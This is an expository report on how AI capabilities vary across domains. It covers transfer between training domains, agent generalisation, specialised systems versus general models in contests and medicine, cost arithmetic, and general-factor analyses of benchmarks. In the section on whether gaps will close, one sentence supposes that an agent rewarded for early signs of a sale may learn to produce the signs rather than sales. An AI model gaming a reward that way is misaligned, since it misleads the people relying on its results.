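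The failures don't divide neatly into verifiable and open-ended tasks either. The agents broke strict page limits, which a one-line program could have checked. They also had access to AI reviewers, which identified many of the faults that human experts later found and never recommended acceptance. The agents made poor use of this criticism, mostly responding by adding caveats. Training on such criticism might help, although a reviewer that can spot a bad paper may not recognise an excellent one.

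An earlier experiment from the same project suggests that messy work may be less of an obstacle for agents. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it on the App Store. It needed one avoidable intervention, after it lost track of where it had stored some credentials. The job was long and involved outside systems, but it had a clear criterion for completion.

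### What mathematics training does to other skills

Missing graders and simulators would matter less if training in one domain improved performance in others, an effect called transfer. A model that learned to check its reasoning in mathematics might do the same when reading a contract.

Huan, Li and colleagues tested this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025). They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on mathematics alone. One copy learned by supervised fine-tuning, which means imitating worked examples, here correct solutions from a larger model. Another learned by reinforcement, with a reward for correct answers to the same problems. These are some of their results, in per cent.

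| Test | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Spotting fabricated content (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

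Both copies became much better at mathematics and planning. But the copy that imitated solutions became worse at programming and far worse at following instructions, and it almost stopped passing the test for fabricated content. Researchers call such severe losses catastrophic forgetting. Huan and colleagues also surveyed more than 20 publicly available reasoning models and found that whether a model was trained by imitation or reinforcement predicted transfer better than its size or design did.

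The researchers think reinforcement does less damage because it changes the model less. On mathematics problems, the model's internal representations shifted by an average of 8.5 in the copy trained by reinforcement and 19.2 in the copy trained by imitation. This makes sense, since reinforcement adjusts the odds of answers the model already gives, whereas imitation trains it to reproduce another model's writing.

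Some apparent transfer is just better formatting. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a model to find counterexamples to mathematical statements, then tested it on MATH-500, a standard test. Its score rose from 0.13 to 0.55 after imitation training and to 0.65 after reinforcement learning. The starting score was low largely because the model didn't put its answers in the required template, so the 10 points gained from reinforcement learning are a better guide to what it learned about reasoning than the full 52-point gain. Formatting may also account for part of the jump in planning described above, since both copies made that jump.

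In the training described so far, the reward came from an exact check. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, compared this with a reward model, which learns from human preferences to estimate how good a reply is. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each, one on mathematics with exact checking and another on ordinary conversation with the reward model.

The conversation copy's score on MATH-500 rose from 71.6% before training to 79.2%, almost matching the mathematics copy's 79.8%. Both also gained about 24 points on a programming test. But on AlpacaEval, a conversation test in which a judge model compares replies, the mathematics copy rose from 4.3% to only 29.9%, while the conversation copy reached 61.2%.

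Training can produce large gains with a rough grader instead of exact checks, even in mathematics. Rough grading works for chat partly because people can read and judge a reply in seconds. Their preference between two replies is much weaker evidence of which legal strategy would win in court.

Other results on transfer between fields are mixed. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a model scored about 97% on logic tests after training on logic, but only about 30% after training on mathematics or science. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) also reports that logic, simulation and work on tables gained little from training in other fields, while mathematics, programming and science gained much more. Both papers suggest that pretraining explains the difference. If the pretraining data covered a subject well, practice in almost any kind of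 reasoning may help the model use what it learned.

Studies can differ even on whether training in one subject helps or hurts performance in another. Mathematics training improved programming in both Huan's and Yin's reinforcement learning experiments, but *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that it often made programming worse. In the same study, training on code generally helped a model that had already learned to follow instructions, but it could hurt a model fresh from pretraining because the rigid format of code carried over into its other answers. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), models trained on games remained poor at the games but improved at algebra by 21.8%, a result that would be hard to predict from the subjects alone.

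### Agents in unfamiliar environments

Transfer seems to be weaker when an agent has to act over many steps. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, used reinforcement learning to train small Qwen2.5 models in one of five text environments (an online shop, a search task, a household, a crafting game and a grid world) and tested them in all five. The larger model, with 7 billion parameters, gained about 41 points on average in the environment where it trained and 3.4 points in the others.

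Within one environment, skills carried over well. Training on only the easy shopping tasks raised the score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. Between environments, the average gain was small, but some individual effects were large. Practice at searching raised the model's overall shopping score from 28.6 to 47.1, because the model learned to pick out key details and search for them. Practice in the grid world instead cut the score to 10.3. The grid world lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on that list, which the shop doesn't provide.

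This is negative transfer, and it also occurs in visual games. *Gym-V* (2026) attributes the worst cases to a "default strategy" that works in one game and is wrong in another. Training on a broad range of tasks transferred better than training on a narrow one.

Liu and colleagues found a more regular loss, with an agent's performance in other environments falling as it improved in its training environment. They call this a generalization tax. Their models had already had some training in the test environments, so they may have had more skill there to lose than Xi and colleagues' models did.

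Surface resemblance was a poor guide to which environments would help. Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, prepared agents for the science laboratory better than a simulated household did, although the household tasks look more like laboratory work. Liu and colleagues found that the most useful environments gave the agent more information to sort through and required more planning. Adding irrelevant details to an environment improved transfer, and having the agent reason step by step helped preserve it.

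*From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 300 environments, similarly suggests comparing domains by the skills they demand. Healthcare and web navigation have little in common as subjects, but both rely heavily on deduction.

Better training can help agents transfer their skills to unfamiliar tools, though from a low base. In *SEAL* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning improved agents' scores with such tools by about one point. When the training environments developed along with the agent, the gains were 2.2 to 4.3 times as large. The largest gain was in a retail test, where one model's score rose from 16.7% to 26.3%, which is still far too low for use in a real shop.

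Forgetting may be less of an obstacle than these losses suggest. Xi and colleagues trained an agent first in the shop and then in the crafting game. Its shopping score fell only from 86.5 to 86.3, and it did slightly better at crafting than an agent trained only on crafting. Training in all five environments one after another worked about as well as mixing them together, apart from some forgetting in the household and search tasks. One model can evidently learn many skills if it is trained on each.

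All of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones. GPT-6 Astra's speed at learning new games suggests that large models with broad training transfer more. But OpenAI hasn't published a controlled comparison that would show how much of this speed comes from practice on similar games.

### Will the gaps close?

One forecast is that these gaps will close as developers build environments and graders for more kinds of work. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that forecasters should look beyond what AI can do now, to factors such as the training data and the cost of reward signals in each domain. On this view, law and sales are more expensive to train for than programming, but AI will become competent at them too once the training is worth the cost.

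Progress could also be sudden. One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* argues that a single weak skill can hold back many abilities, so fixing it improves them all at once. Toner describes another common argument, that AI will soon automate AI research and then fix its own weaknesses.

If this forecast is right, an agent's performance in any domain, whether accounting or event planning, should rise within months of its developers building a good training environment for that domain. As developers build more environments, agents should also improve in environments they were not trained in. Agents would still have weaknesses, but few would last more than one or two generations of models.

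The rival forecast is that the gaps will persist where results are slow, disputed or unrecorded. Slowness alone could be a serious obstacle. In Yin and colleagues' main training runs, 60 rounds of attempts and updates took about three hours. If each round took three months because developers had to see whether a sale went through, 60 rounds would take 15 years. Developers could use fewer rounds. They could also reward early signs of success instead of the sale, but then the agent may learn to produce those signs rather than sales.

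Old records are only a partial substitute. A court file shows what happened after the argument a lawyer made, but reinforcement learning requires the result of the argument the model would have made. Toner adds that in some settings adversaries try to make the AI fail, and that some work that seems mental depends on having been there in person.

If the gaps persist, agents' lead in mathematics and programming should keep growing. Scores on legal and sales tests might also rise, but similar results in actual practice would come much later. Within each profession, agents would take over the parts that are easy to check and leave the rest to people, which would limit the overall gain. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, makes this argument about AI research. If half of a project becomes a hundred times faster and the other half doesn't change, the whole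 project is only about twice as fast. AI could keep improving even with these gaps, and Toner expects that it could still be very disruptive in the short run and might eventually surpass people at most or all tasks.

The experiments with small agents fit parts of both forecasts. Agents improve greatly in the environment they practise in, which supports the first forecast, but little of that improvement transfers to other environments, so training elsewhere may not help much in domains that are hard to simulate. Unless transfer is much stronger in the largest models, the gaps will probably close one domain at a time, ending with domains where feedback is slow and success is disputed.

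Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment with newer models and more papers. If those models write acceptable papers without having trained on open-ended research, transfer from other tasks will have produced an ability that training against a grader could not. If they succeed only after extensive practice at such research, that would favour the plainer version of the first forecast, in which each domain needs its own training environment. Several more rounds of rejections, while scores on verifiable tasks kept rising, would be the first real evidence that the chasm is growing.

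## Specialised systems compared with general models

If AI agents gain competence one domain at a time, a company that wants an agent for a single kind of work can either pay for a specialised one now or use a general model and expect the next release to be better. Several contests and clinical tests have compared the two kinds of system on the same tasks.

Some of these specialists, such as chess engines, are built for a single task. Others are general models with extra training or a scaffold for one job. These can improve whenever the underlying general model improves, so their successes may also reflect the general model's abilities.

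### Programming contests

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) gives school pupils six programming problems worth 100 points each, with partial credit for easier versions called subtasks. OpenAI made a specialist model, o1-ioi, by giving its general reasoning model, o1, more reinforcement learning on programming. In 2024 it ran o1-ioi under the contestants' conditions of ten hours in total and at most 50 submissions per problem.

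OpenAI's staff also designed a contest strategy for it, which *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes. The system generated 10,000 candidate programs for each subtask and wrote test inputs to run them on. It grouped programs that gave identical outputs, ranked the groups, and submitted the most promising programs, starting with the hardest subtask. This earned 213 points, about the middle of the field. Picking 50 programs at random would have earned 156 on average.

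OpenAI later gave the same six problems to o3, a newer model with more reinforcement learning and no hand-made contest strategy. For each problem, o3 produced about 1,000 programs, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to generate. o3 scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of roughly 360. During training, it had developed its own way of checking a fast program, by writing a slow but simple one and comparing their outputs.

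Ratings on Codeforces, a programming contest website, show the separate effects of training and strategy. The general model o1 had a rating of 1673. Specialised training raised this to 1807, and adding the full hand-made strategy raised it to 2214. The next general model, o3, reached 2724, but it had much more training than the specialised system. o3 also took the IOI test after the event, although its training data ended before the contest.

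Those scores are now out of date, and a specialised system holds the record for 2026. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes how NVIDIA adapted its general model Nemotron-3-Ultra to programming contests. The adapted model ran unofficially during IOI 2026, under the contestants' limits on time, submissions and internet access. It scored 535.4 out of 600, and the best human scored 498.27. The model used up to 760 GPUs, which no contestant had.

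Most of the system's strength seems to come from its search procedure, GenCorrect. In each of five rounds, GenCorrect generates 200 programs, submits ten that differ from one another, and uses their scores to guide the next round. On the IOI 2025 problems, the unadapted model averaged about 273 points with a single attempt at each problem. An early version of the specialist averaged 304, and GenCorrect raised that to 502. The adjustments made for IOI 2026 may have added little, because the standard procedure averaged 521.72 on that year's problems and sometimes scored higher than the live run.

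A general model was still better at single attempts. GLM-5.2, an openly available Chinese model, earned 66.0% of the points on IOI 2025, while the specialist earned 59.4%, even after training on solutions that GLM-5.2 had written. GLM-5.2 might well have beaten the specialist with the same search procedure and hardware. At the end of 2026, the best documented contest system is a specialist, but its lead doesn't show that specialised training beats general training.

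### The Mathematical Olympiad

General models overtook specialised systems at the International Mathematical Olympiad between 2024 and 2025. The contest has six problems worth seven points each, and contestants must write full proofs.

| Year | System | Score out of 42 | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | Experts translated the problems; up to three days per problem |
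| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | 35 | Ordinary language; 4.5-hour sessions; extra mathematics training and hints |
| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | 35 | Ordinary language; 4.5-hour sessions; no tools or internet |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 42 | Ordinary language; no tools; a limit on output length |

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes the first two systems. AlphaProof searched for proofs in the formal language Lean, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled only geometry. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds once someone had translated it into a formal language. Neither system solved the two problems in combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangements), and their combined score was one point short of gold.

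A year later Google DeepMind entered a version of its general Gemini model. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, say that it had received additional training on mathematics, a curated collection of good solutions, and general tips for Olympiad problems. It is best described as a general model prepared for the Olympiad. By contrast, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI said its model wasn't specific to the IMO and used only general-purpose techniques.

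These models were not yet publicly available, and the models that *MathArena* (2025) tested on the same contest scored below 40%. By July 2026 that gap had closed. Anthropic reports in its system card that Claude Opus 5, a general model, wrote four solutions to each of the six problems, and that a panel of three AI models judged all 24 correct. Human experts marked one solution per problem and gave each full marks. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) also reports a perfect score for a model from a Chinese social media company.

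The Olympiad therefore no longer distinguishes between the best systems, and a specialist has no points left to gain on it. A computer can check AlphaProof's proofs because they are written in Lean, but it can check a general model's Lean proofs just as well.

### Clinical questions

In medicine, two tests from June 2026 led to opposite conclusions. Both included OpenEvidence, a tool that uses medical literature to answer doctors' questions and cites its sources.

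The first came from Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes their comparison of OpenEvidence and a second clinical tool, UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. A panel of AI models graded the responses to 500 questions from two standard medical benchmarks, and the general models did better. Peer reviewers objected that general models might have seen the answers in training. The researchers then added 100 questions based on real queries from physicians and had three blinded physicians assess each response, and the general models again did better.

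Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) found the reverse in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They had 149 practising physicians compare pairs of answers to 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence, without telling them which system had written each answer. The figures below are the share of comparisons a system won on accuracy minus the share it lost, in percentage points.

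| System | Accuracy: wins minus losses |
|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 |

Many of the comparisons were ties. Against GPT-5.5, for example, OpenEvidence won 45.0%, lost 14.7% and tied the rest. The physicians tended to prefer longer answers, which hurt GPT-5.5 because its answer was the shorter one in 83% of its comparisons. But OpenEvidence came out ahead whether its answers were longer or shorter, so length doesn't explain its lead.

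Each study has a weakness that favours its winner. OpenEvidence helped develop and run the data collection for the second study, paid the physicians, and supplied the questions from its own users. It still led, by a smaller margin of 14.1 points, on questions from the public benchmark HealthBench. OpenEvidence has accused Oermann's group of an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying that the researchers had wanted access to its system for a competing product. Oermann stands by the study and its disclosures. Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT, who was not involved in that study, told Spichak that an overall ranking by physicians would favour the more fluent general models.

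The choice of questions may explain the reversal, since OpenEvidence has had a strong incentive to tune its product to the questions its users ask. Newer general models don't explain it, because the study that OpenEvidence won used later versions of GPT and Claude. AI graders probably don't explain it either. When Feng and colleagues had AI models repeat the physicians' comparisons, the models disagreed with the physicians about the lower rankings but generally agreed on the winner.

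The evidence is clearer for medical models tested on their own, rather than as part of a product. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that most medically trained models did no better than several general ones. The exception was Google's MedGemma-27B, which often ranked second. In *PsychiatryBench*, MedGemma averaged 78.5%, close to the 80.2% of the far larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. It did especially well at classifying specific disorders, but scored 81.7% on management plans, where the best general models did much better. The medical models in such tests are often smaller or older than the general ones, so the results can't show that medical training is useless.

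As of late 2026, neither specialised systems nor general models have a secure lead on clinical questions. OpenAI and Anthropic have both replaced the models tested in these studies. Ghassemi also thinks there is too little evidence that any of these systems improves patients' health, which is separate from whether physicians like the answers.

### Where specialists still lead

Specialised systems, rather than a language model alone, remain the practical choice for forecasting the weather, playing chess, predicting protein structures and driving. The case for them rests mainly on the nature of these tasks rather than on recent direct comparisons with general models.

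AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional positions of a protein's atoms from its amino acid sequence. It learned from well over 100,000 structures measured in laboratories and from comparing related sequences across species. General language models can read a sequence written as a string of letters, but they have had little practice at producing coordinates for thousands of atoms.

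Weather models work with numbers for temperature, wind and pressure at points across the globe. GraphCast, another Google DeepMind system, learned from about four decades of such records and can produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single chip. A general model could explain the forecast to a farmer, but calculating one by writing out millions of numbers as text would be slow and take a lot of computing power.

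The specialist's advantage in chess is harder to explain by the type of data, since people have published millions of games in a simple written notation. The advantage comes from speed. Stockfish, a free chess engine, examines millions of positions per second on an ordinary computer and plays far better than any human. A language model that reasons in words examines a tiny fraction of that number. An agent with access to a computer could download Stockfish and play its moves, but the specialised system would still be choosing them.

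A self-driving car at 100 km/h covers 28 metres every second, so a model that thinks for ten seconds before braking is too slow, however good its decision. The car must also combine cameras with other sensors and keep working when it loses its internet connection. Of the four domains, driving may be the one where general models contribute most in future, because their broad knowledge could help a car interpret unfamiliar scenes, although they would still have to run quickly on the hardware in the car.

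### What separates the two groups

Overlap with language explains most of the pattern. Contest programs, proofs and answers to doctors are all text, and general models have plenty of related text to learn from, unlike with atomic coordinates and weather grids. Results within medicine fit this explanation. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, which introduces MedGemma, reports that the model's advantage for its size was greatest on medical images, where it beat much larger general models.

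Speed explains why specialised systems beat general models at chess, and it adds to the difficulty of driving. But general models can also be the faster ones. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof needed up to three days for a problem in 2024, while the general models of 2025 finished within a 4.5-hour session.

The need for guarantees explains the present pattern less well. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) argues for specialised systems partly on the ground that machine learning has failed to match good practice in safety engineering and formal verification (mathematical proof that software does what its specification requires). A narrow task is easier to specify and test. But AlphaFold and GraphCast are neural networks too, and their users rely on them because of their record of accurate predictions, without any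 proof that the next one will be right.

Developers also have a commercial reason to keep using specialised systems. The protein structures used to train AlphaFold are public, so a developer could train a general model on them. But there is little reason to do so while a general model can run AlphaFold as a tool. Continued use of a specialised system is therefore weak evidence that a general model couldn't learn the task.

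### Small models and routing

A specialised model that scores slightly below the best general model may still be the better choice if it is much cheaper to run. Developers usually make one by fine-tuning a small existing model on examples of one kind of work. A larger model often writes these examples.

Ficek and colleagues adapted Nemotron-3-Nano, which uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, to competitive programming. They trained it on 1.2 million worked solutions from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a general model, and then used reinforcement learning. Its score for single attempts on IOI 2025 rose from 21.7% to 48.5%. The unadapted Nemotron-3-Ultra scored 45.5%. It uses 55 billion parameters for each token, so it needs roughly 18 times as much computation for text of the same length. The larger model still had a small lead on two other programming tests.

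Running costs can differ even more. The MedGemma paper puts the computing cost of the smallest version at one five-hundredth that of the most expensive model in the comparison. This small version scored only slightly lower on general tests than the ordinary model of the same size.

Specialisation doesn't always save money, because one way to specialise a general model is to surround it with extra steps, each of which adds to the cost of running it. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which clinical agents built this way were modestly more accurate than the plain models, but in some settings used more than ten times as much text and took more than twice as long.

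A specialised system's cheapest competitor is often a small general model rather than the leading one. In *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, Cline, a company that makes a coding agent, ran eight models on the six IMO problems of 2026. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold cutoff, for 12 cents. Cline found this roughly 140 times cheaper than Claude Fable 5, which implies that the larger model cost about $17. This was a single run, but a company would still struggle to justify training an Olympiad specialist to save money when a general model can reach gold at that price.

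Routing lets a user save money without giving up the expensive model. A router is a program that decides which model should handle each request. In one common arrangement the cheap model tries first, a check follows, and the expensive model receives only the tasks that fail. The average cost per task is then

C = c + k + p × g,

where c is the cost of the cheap attempt, k the cost of the check, p the share of tasks passed on, and g the cost of the expensive model. Cline's figures work out at about $0.02 and $2.80 per problem. If the check were free and 30% of problems went to the expensive model, the average would be $0.02 + 0.3 × $2.80 = $0.86, a saving of 69%. If each check cost $0.50, the average would be $1.36 and the saving 51%.

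The savings therefore depend on how easily someone can tell a good answer from a bad one. Running code against tests costs almost nothing, but paying a lawyer to read every draft contract may cost more than using the expensive model. A poor check also misses the cheap model's mistakes.

Some routers choose a model from the request alone and skip the check. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a Boston medical centre, makes this choice himself. He told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up things like drug doses and takes difficult cases to a general model.

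### When a specialist pays for itself

Suppose a company spends $2 million on a specialist that does each task for $0.05 less than a general model. It recovers the money after

$2,000,000 / $0.05 = 40 million tasks.

At 100,000 tasks a day, the company would take 400 days to break even. If a better general model makes the specialised system obsolete after six months, the company will have recovered less than half of its money. To break even in six months, it would need about 220,000 tasks a day.

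This calculation assumes that the saving stays at five cents a task, but the saving shrinks as the general model becomes cheaper. If the general model initially costs six cents a task and the specialist costs one cent, halving the general model's price cuts the saving from five cents to two. A company starting at that point would need 100 million tasks. The table compares a constant price for the general model with one that falls steadily, halving every year. The specialist's price stays at one cent, and the company stops using it once the general model costs the same.

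| Tasks per day | Break-even at constant prices | Break-even if the general model's price halves yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4,000 days | Never |
| 100,000 | 400 days | Never |
| 200,000 | 200 days | 271 days |
| 1,000,000 | 40 days | 42 days |

At 100,000 tasks a day, the total saving reaches about $1.7 million before the two prices meet, about two years and seven months after the start, so a project that looked certain to pay for itself in 13 months never does. At a million tasks a day, the company recovers its money so quickly that falling prices hardly matter. The halving rate is only an illustration, and the specialist's running costs would probably fall too, which would increase the saving.

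Quality can matter more than either price. If the specialist makes one extra mistake per 1,000 tasks and each mistake costs $50 to fix, the extra mistakes add five cents per task and cancel the whole saving. A new general model that makes fewer mistakes can therefore displace a specialist without a price cut.

How soon that happens depends on the domain, because a new release doesn't improve everything equally. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 43.3 on FrontierBench, a set of hard science and engineering tasks, about double the 21.1 of its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8. On HealthBench Professional, the score rose only from 57.4 to 59.8. That release would have been a greater threat to a specialised engineering system than to a medical one.

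A specialist's owner can respond by fine-tuning a newer base model on the same examples. The owner may have spent much of the original $2 million on collecting those examples and building tests, which remain useful. If the second version costs $300,000 and saves the same five cents per task, it breaks even after 6 million tasks. A company that plans to do this is investing mainly in its data and tests, and can treat each model as disposable.

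A specialised system can be worthwhile at volumes far below those in the table when a task needs a fast response. A factory that must reject a faulty part within a fraction of a second can't wait for a remote model, however cheap it is. The factory will need a specialised system until a general model can run that fast on the factory's own equipment.

Private data can help a specialised model compete with general models in two ways. First, a hospital may refuse to send patient records to an outside company, and a small specialised model can run on a computer in the building. An openly available general model would also work, though, if the hospital could afford the hardware. Second, the hospital may have records that no general model has learned from, such as years of scans matched with later diagnoses. This protects the specialised model more, because new general models might keep improving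 without learning what can be learned from those records.

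## What measurements of ability across domains show

A new general model usually scores higher than its predecessor in most domains, though the gains vary in size. Researchers have studied this pattern in two ways. Some compare models with one another and find that models that do well on one test tend to do well on the rest, as if each model had a single level of ability. Others compare models with people, one domain at a time, and find that every model is nonetheless far stronger in some domains than in others.

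### Extracting a general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed that a single general intelligence explained this. A general factor is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. A common way to find one is principal component analysis (PCA). Suppose four models take three tests and get these invented scores, in per cent.

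| | Mathematics | Coding | Computer use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 30 | 20 | 4 |
| Model 2 | 50 | 60 | 8 |
| Model 3 | 70 | 40 | 16 |
| Model 4 | 90 | 80 | 12 |

PCA first puts the tests on a common scale by subtracting the test's average from each score and dividing the result by the test's standard deviation. Model 4's 90 in mathematics becomes +1.34, because it lies 1.34 standard deviations above the average of 60. PCA then uses the correlations between tests. Mathematics correlates at 0.8 with both coding and computer use, while coding and computer use correlate at only 0.4.

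PCA then looks for the weighted sum of the standardised scores that varies most from model to model, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. (In matrix terms, the weights are the first eigenvector of the correlation matrix.) Here it is

G = 0.64 × mathematics + 0.54 × coding + 0.54 × computer use.

The four models have G scores of −2.32, −0.29, 0.77 and 1.83, with a variance of 2.35. The three standardised tests each have a variance of 1, so G, the first component, accounts for 2.35/3, or 78%, of the total variance. All its weights are positive, so a model with a high G tends to do well on all three tests.

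The remaining components are chosen from weighted sums that are uncorrelated with G. The second component is coding minus computer use, which accounts for another 20%. Model 3 stands out on this component because it is the best of the four at computer use but only third at coding. The last component accounts for the remaining 2%.

A general factor could come from a single underlying capacity or from many separate skills that happen to improve together, since either would produce the same pattern of scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, borrows psychology's distinction between "psychometric g", the statistical pattern, and "psychological g", a real capacity that causes it.

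### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks pair by pair, using rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The median was 0.73. It was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category (mathematics, coding, reasoning or other) and 0.68 for two in different categories. A coding test therefore predicts the order of models on a mathematics test almost as well as it predicts their order on another coding test. Some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common, so the individual correlations are rough. (The notes on method give 15 benchmarks and swap the two category figures, presumably by mistake.)

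This agreement is the reason for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the combined score on which GPT-6 Astra narrowly led Claude Fable 5.1. The index gives each model one capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, s. It then looks for the values that best reproduce the actual results through a logistic curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The index can compare two models that took different tests, as long as other models' results connect those tests. This lets it track progress over many years, even though the leading models eventually approach full marks on any one benchmark. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI scaled them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

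The index also has versions for single domains. Astra's score of 170 in mathematics means that it does as well on mathematics tests as the index would predict for a model with an overall score of 170. The score compares Astra with other models, not with people.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies PCA to the data behind the index. The first component accounted for about half of the variance, and the benchmarks that mattered most to it all had positive weights, between 0.19 and 0.30. Many models lacked scores on some benchmarks, so the analysis filled each gap using the scores of similar models, which may exaggerate how strongly benchmark scores correlate.

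The second component was only slightly larger than random data of the same shape would produce. Models scored high on it if they were good at using computers and acting over many steps, but worse at vision and very hard mathematics than their general level would suggest. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

The dominant first component has two possible explanations. In what the article calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, and developers improve them all because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. The article takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding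 and its models weren't exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries is somewhat stronger evidence, as are the experiments in which small agents gained little outside the environment they trained in, although larger models may transfer more.

### Models released years apart

Scores on different tests are correlated partly because new models are better than old ones at almost everything. Suppose one old model scores 10 in mathematics and 20 in coding, and another scores 20 in mathematics and 10 in coding. One new model scores 80 in mathematics and 90 in coding, and another scores 90 in mathematics and 80 in coding. Within each generation, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at coding, so the correlation between the two scores is −1, but across all four models it is +0.96.

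Real benchmarks have the same problem. Epoch AI mentions one set of tests with results for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. A benchmark that covers only models released within about a year is more likely to rank them differently from other benchmarks.

Krakauer measured how much of the general factor remains after removing the effect of time. The dataset covers 39 models and 14 benchmarks but contains only 42% of the possible scores. The main analysis uses the 19 models that have scores on all five of these tests: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programs) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). The first component accounted for 90% of the variance in scores, compared with 40–60% in typical studies of people.

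Krakauer then fitted a straight line to each test's scores by release date and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. Release date alone explained 47% to 72% of the variance, depending on the test. With this trend removed, the first component still accounted for 77% of the remaining variance. So models that score above the trend in one subject tend to score above it in the others. Size and cost probably explain some of this, because companies release small, cheap models alongside large ones, and the small ones do worse at nearly everything.

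The paper's title refers to a change over time. The first component's share rose and then fell on four of the tests, excluding GPQA Diamond.

| Period | Models | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer links the fall to the arrival of reasoning models, which pulled ahead on hard problems without a matching gain in general knowledge. But the last figure rests on only four models, too few to confirm anything, as Krakauer acknowledges. When Krakauer instead added models one by one in order of release and repeated the analysis each time, the share stayed above 90%. That method reintroduces the effect of time, so it could hide a recent split. The general factor may be weakening, but these data are too limited to show it.

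To look for specialisation beneath the general factor, Krakauer also removed the factor from the five tests. Seven of the ten pairs then correlated negatively, and the average correlation was −0.24. This is weak evidence of trade-offs between skills, because arithmetic alone would produce nearly the same figure. The five tests have almost equal weights in the factor, so each model's five remaining scores must add up to about zero, which pushes the average correlation towards −0.25. Despite this, competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate-level science (+0.59), and school arithmetic with short programs (+0.53), which suggests a modest difference between hard reasoning and routine execution.

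### One factor or several

Other studies disagree about the number of factors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variance. The paper attributes this partly to a flaw in the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews earlier studies that found more than one factor. Burnell and colleagues fitted three factors, for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, to the scores of 29 models. Comprehension correlated with the other two at 0.43 and 0.51, so a general factor could still underlie all three, and the three-factor model fitted the data less well than social science usually requires. Ilić and Gignac studied 591 models and found a general factor that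 accounted for 65.6% of the variance, and a second factor for reading, writing and specialised knowledge.

These results depend on which systems are tested. The studies cover language models, most of which were trained on similar text. A chess engine or a protein predictor would score nothing on most of the tests, and Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can get a low index score even if it is very capable in its own field.

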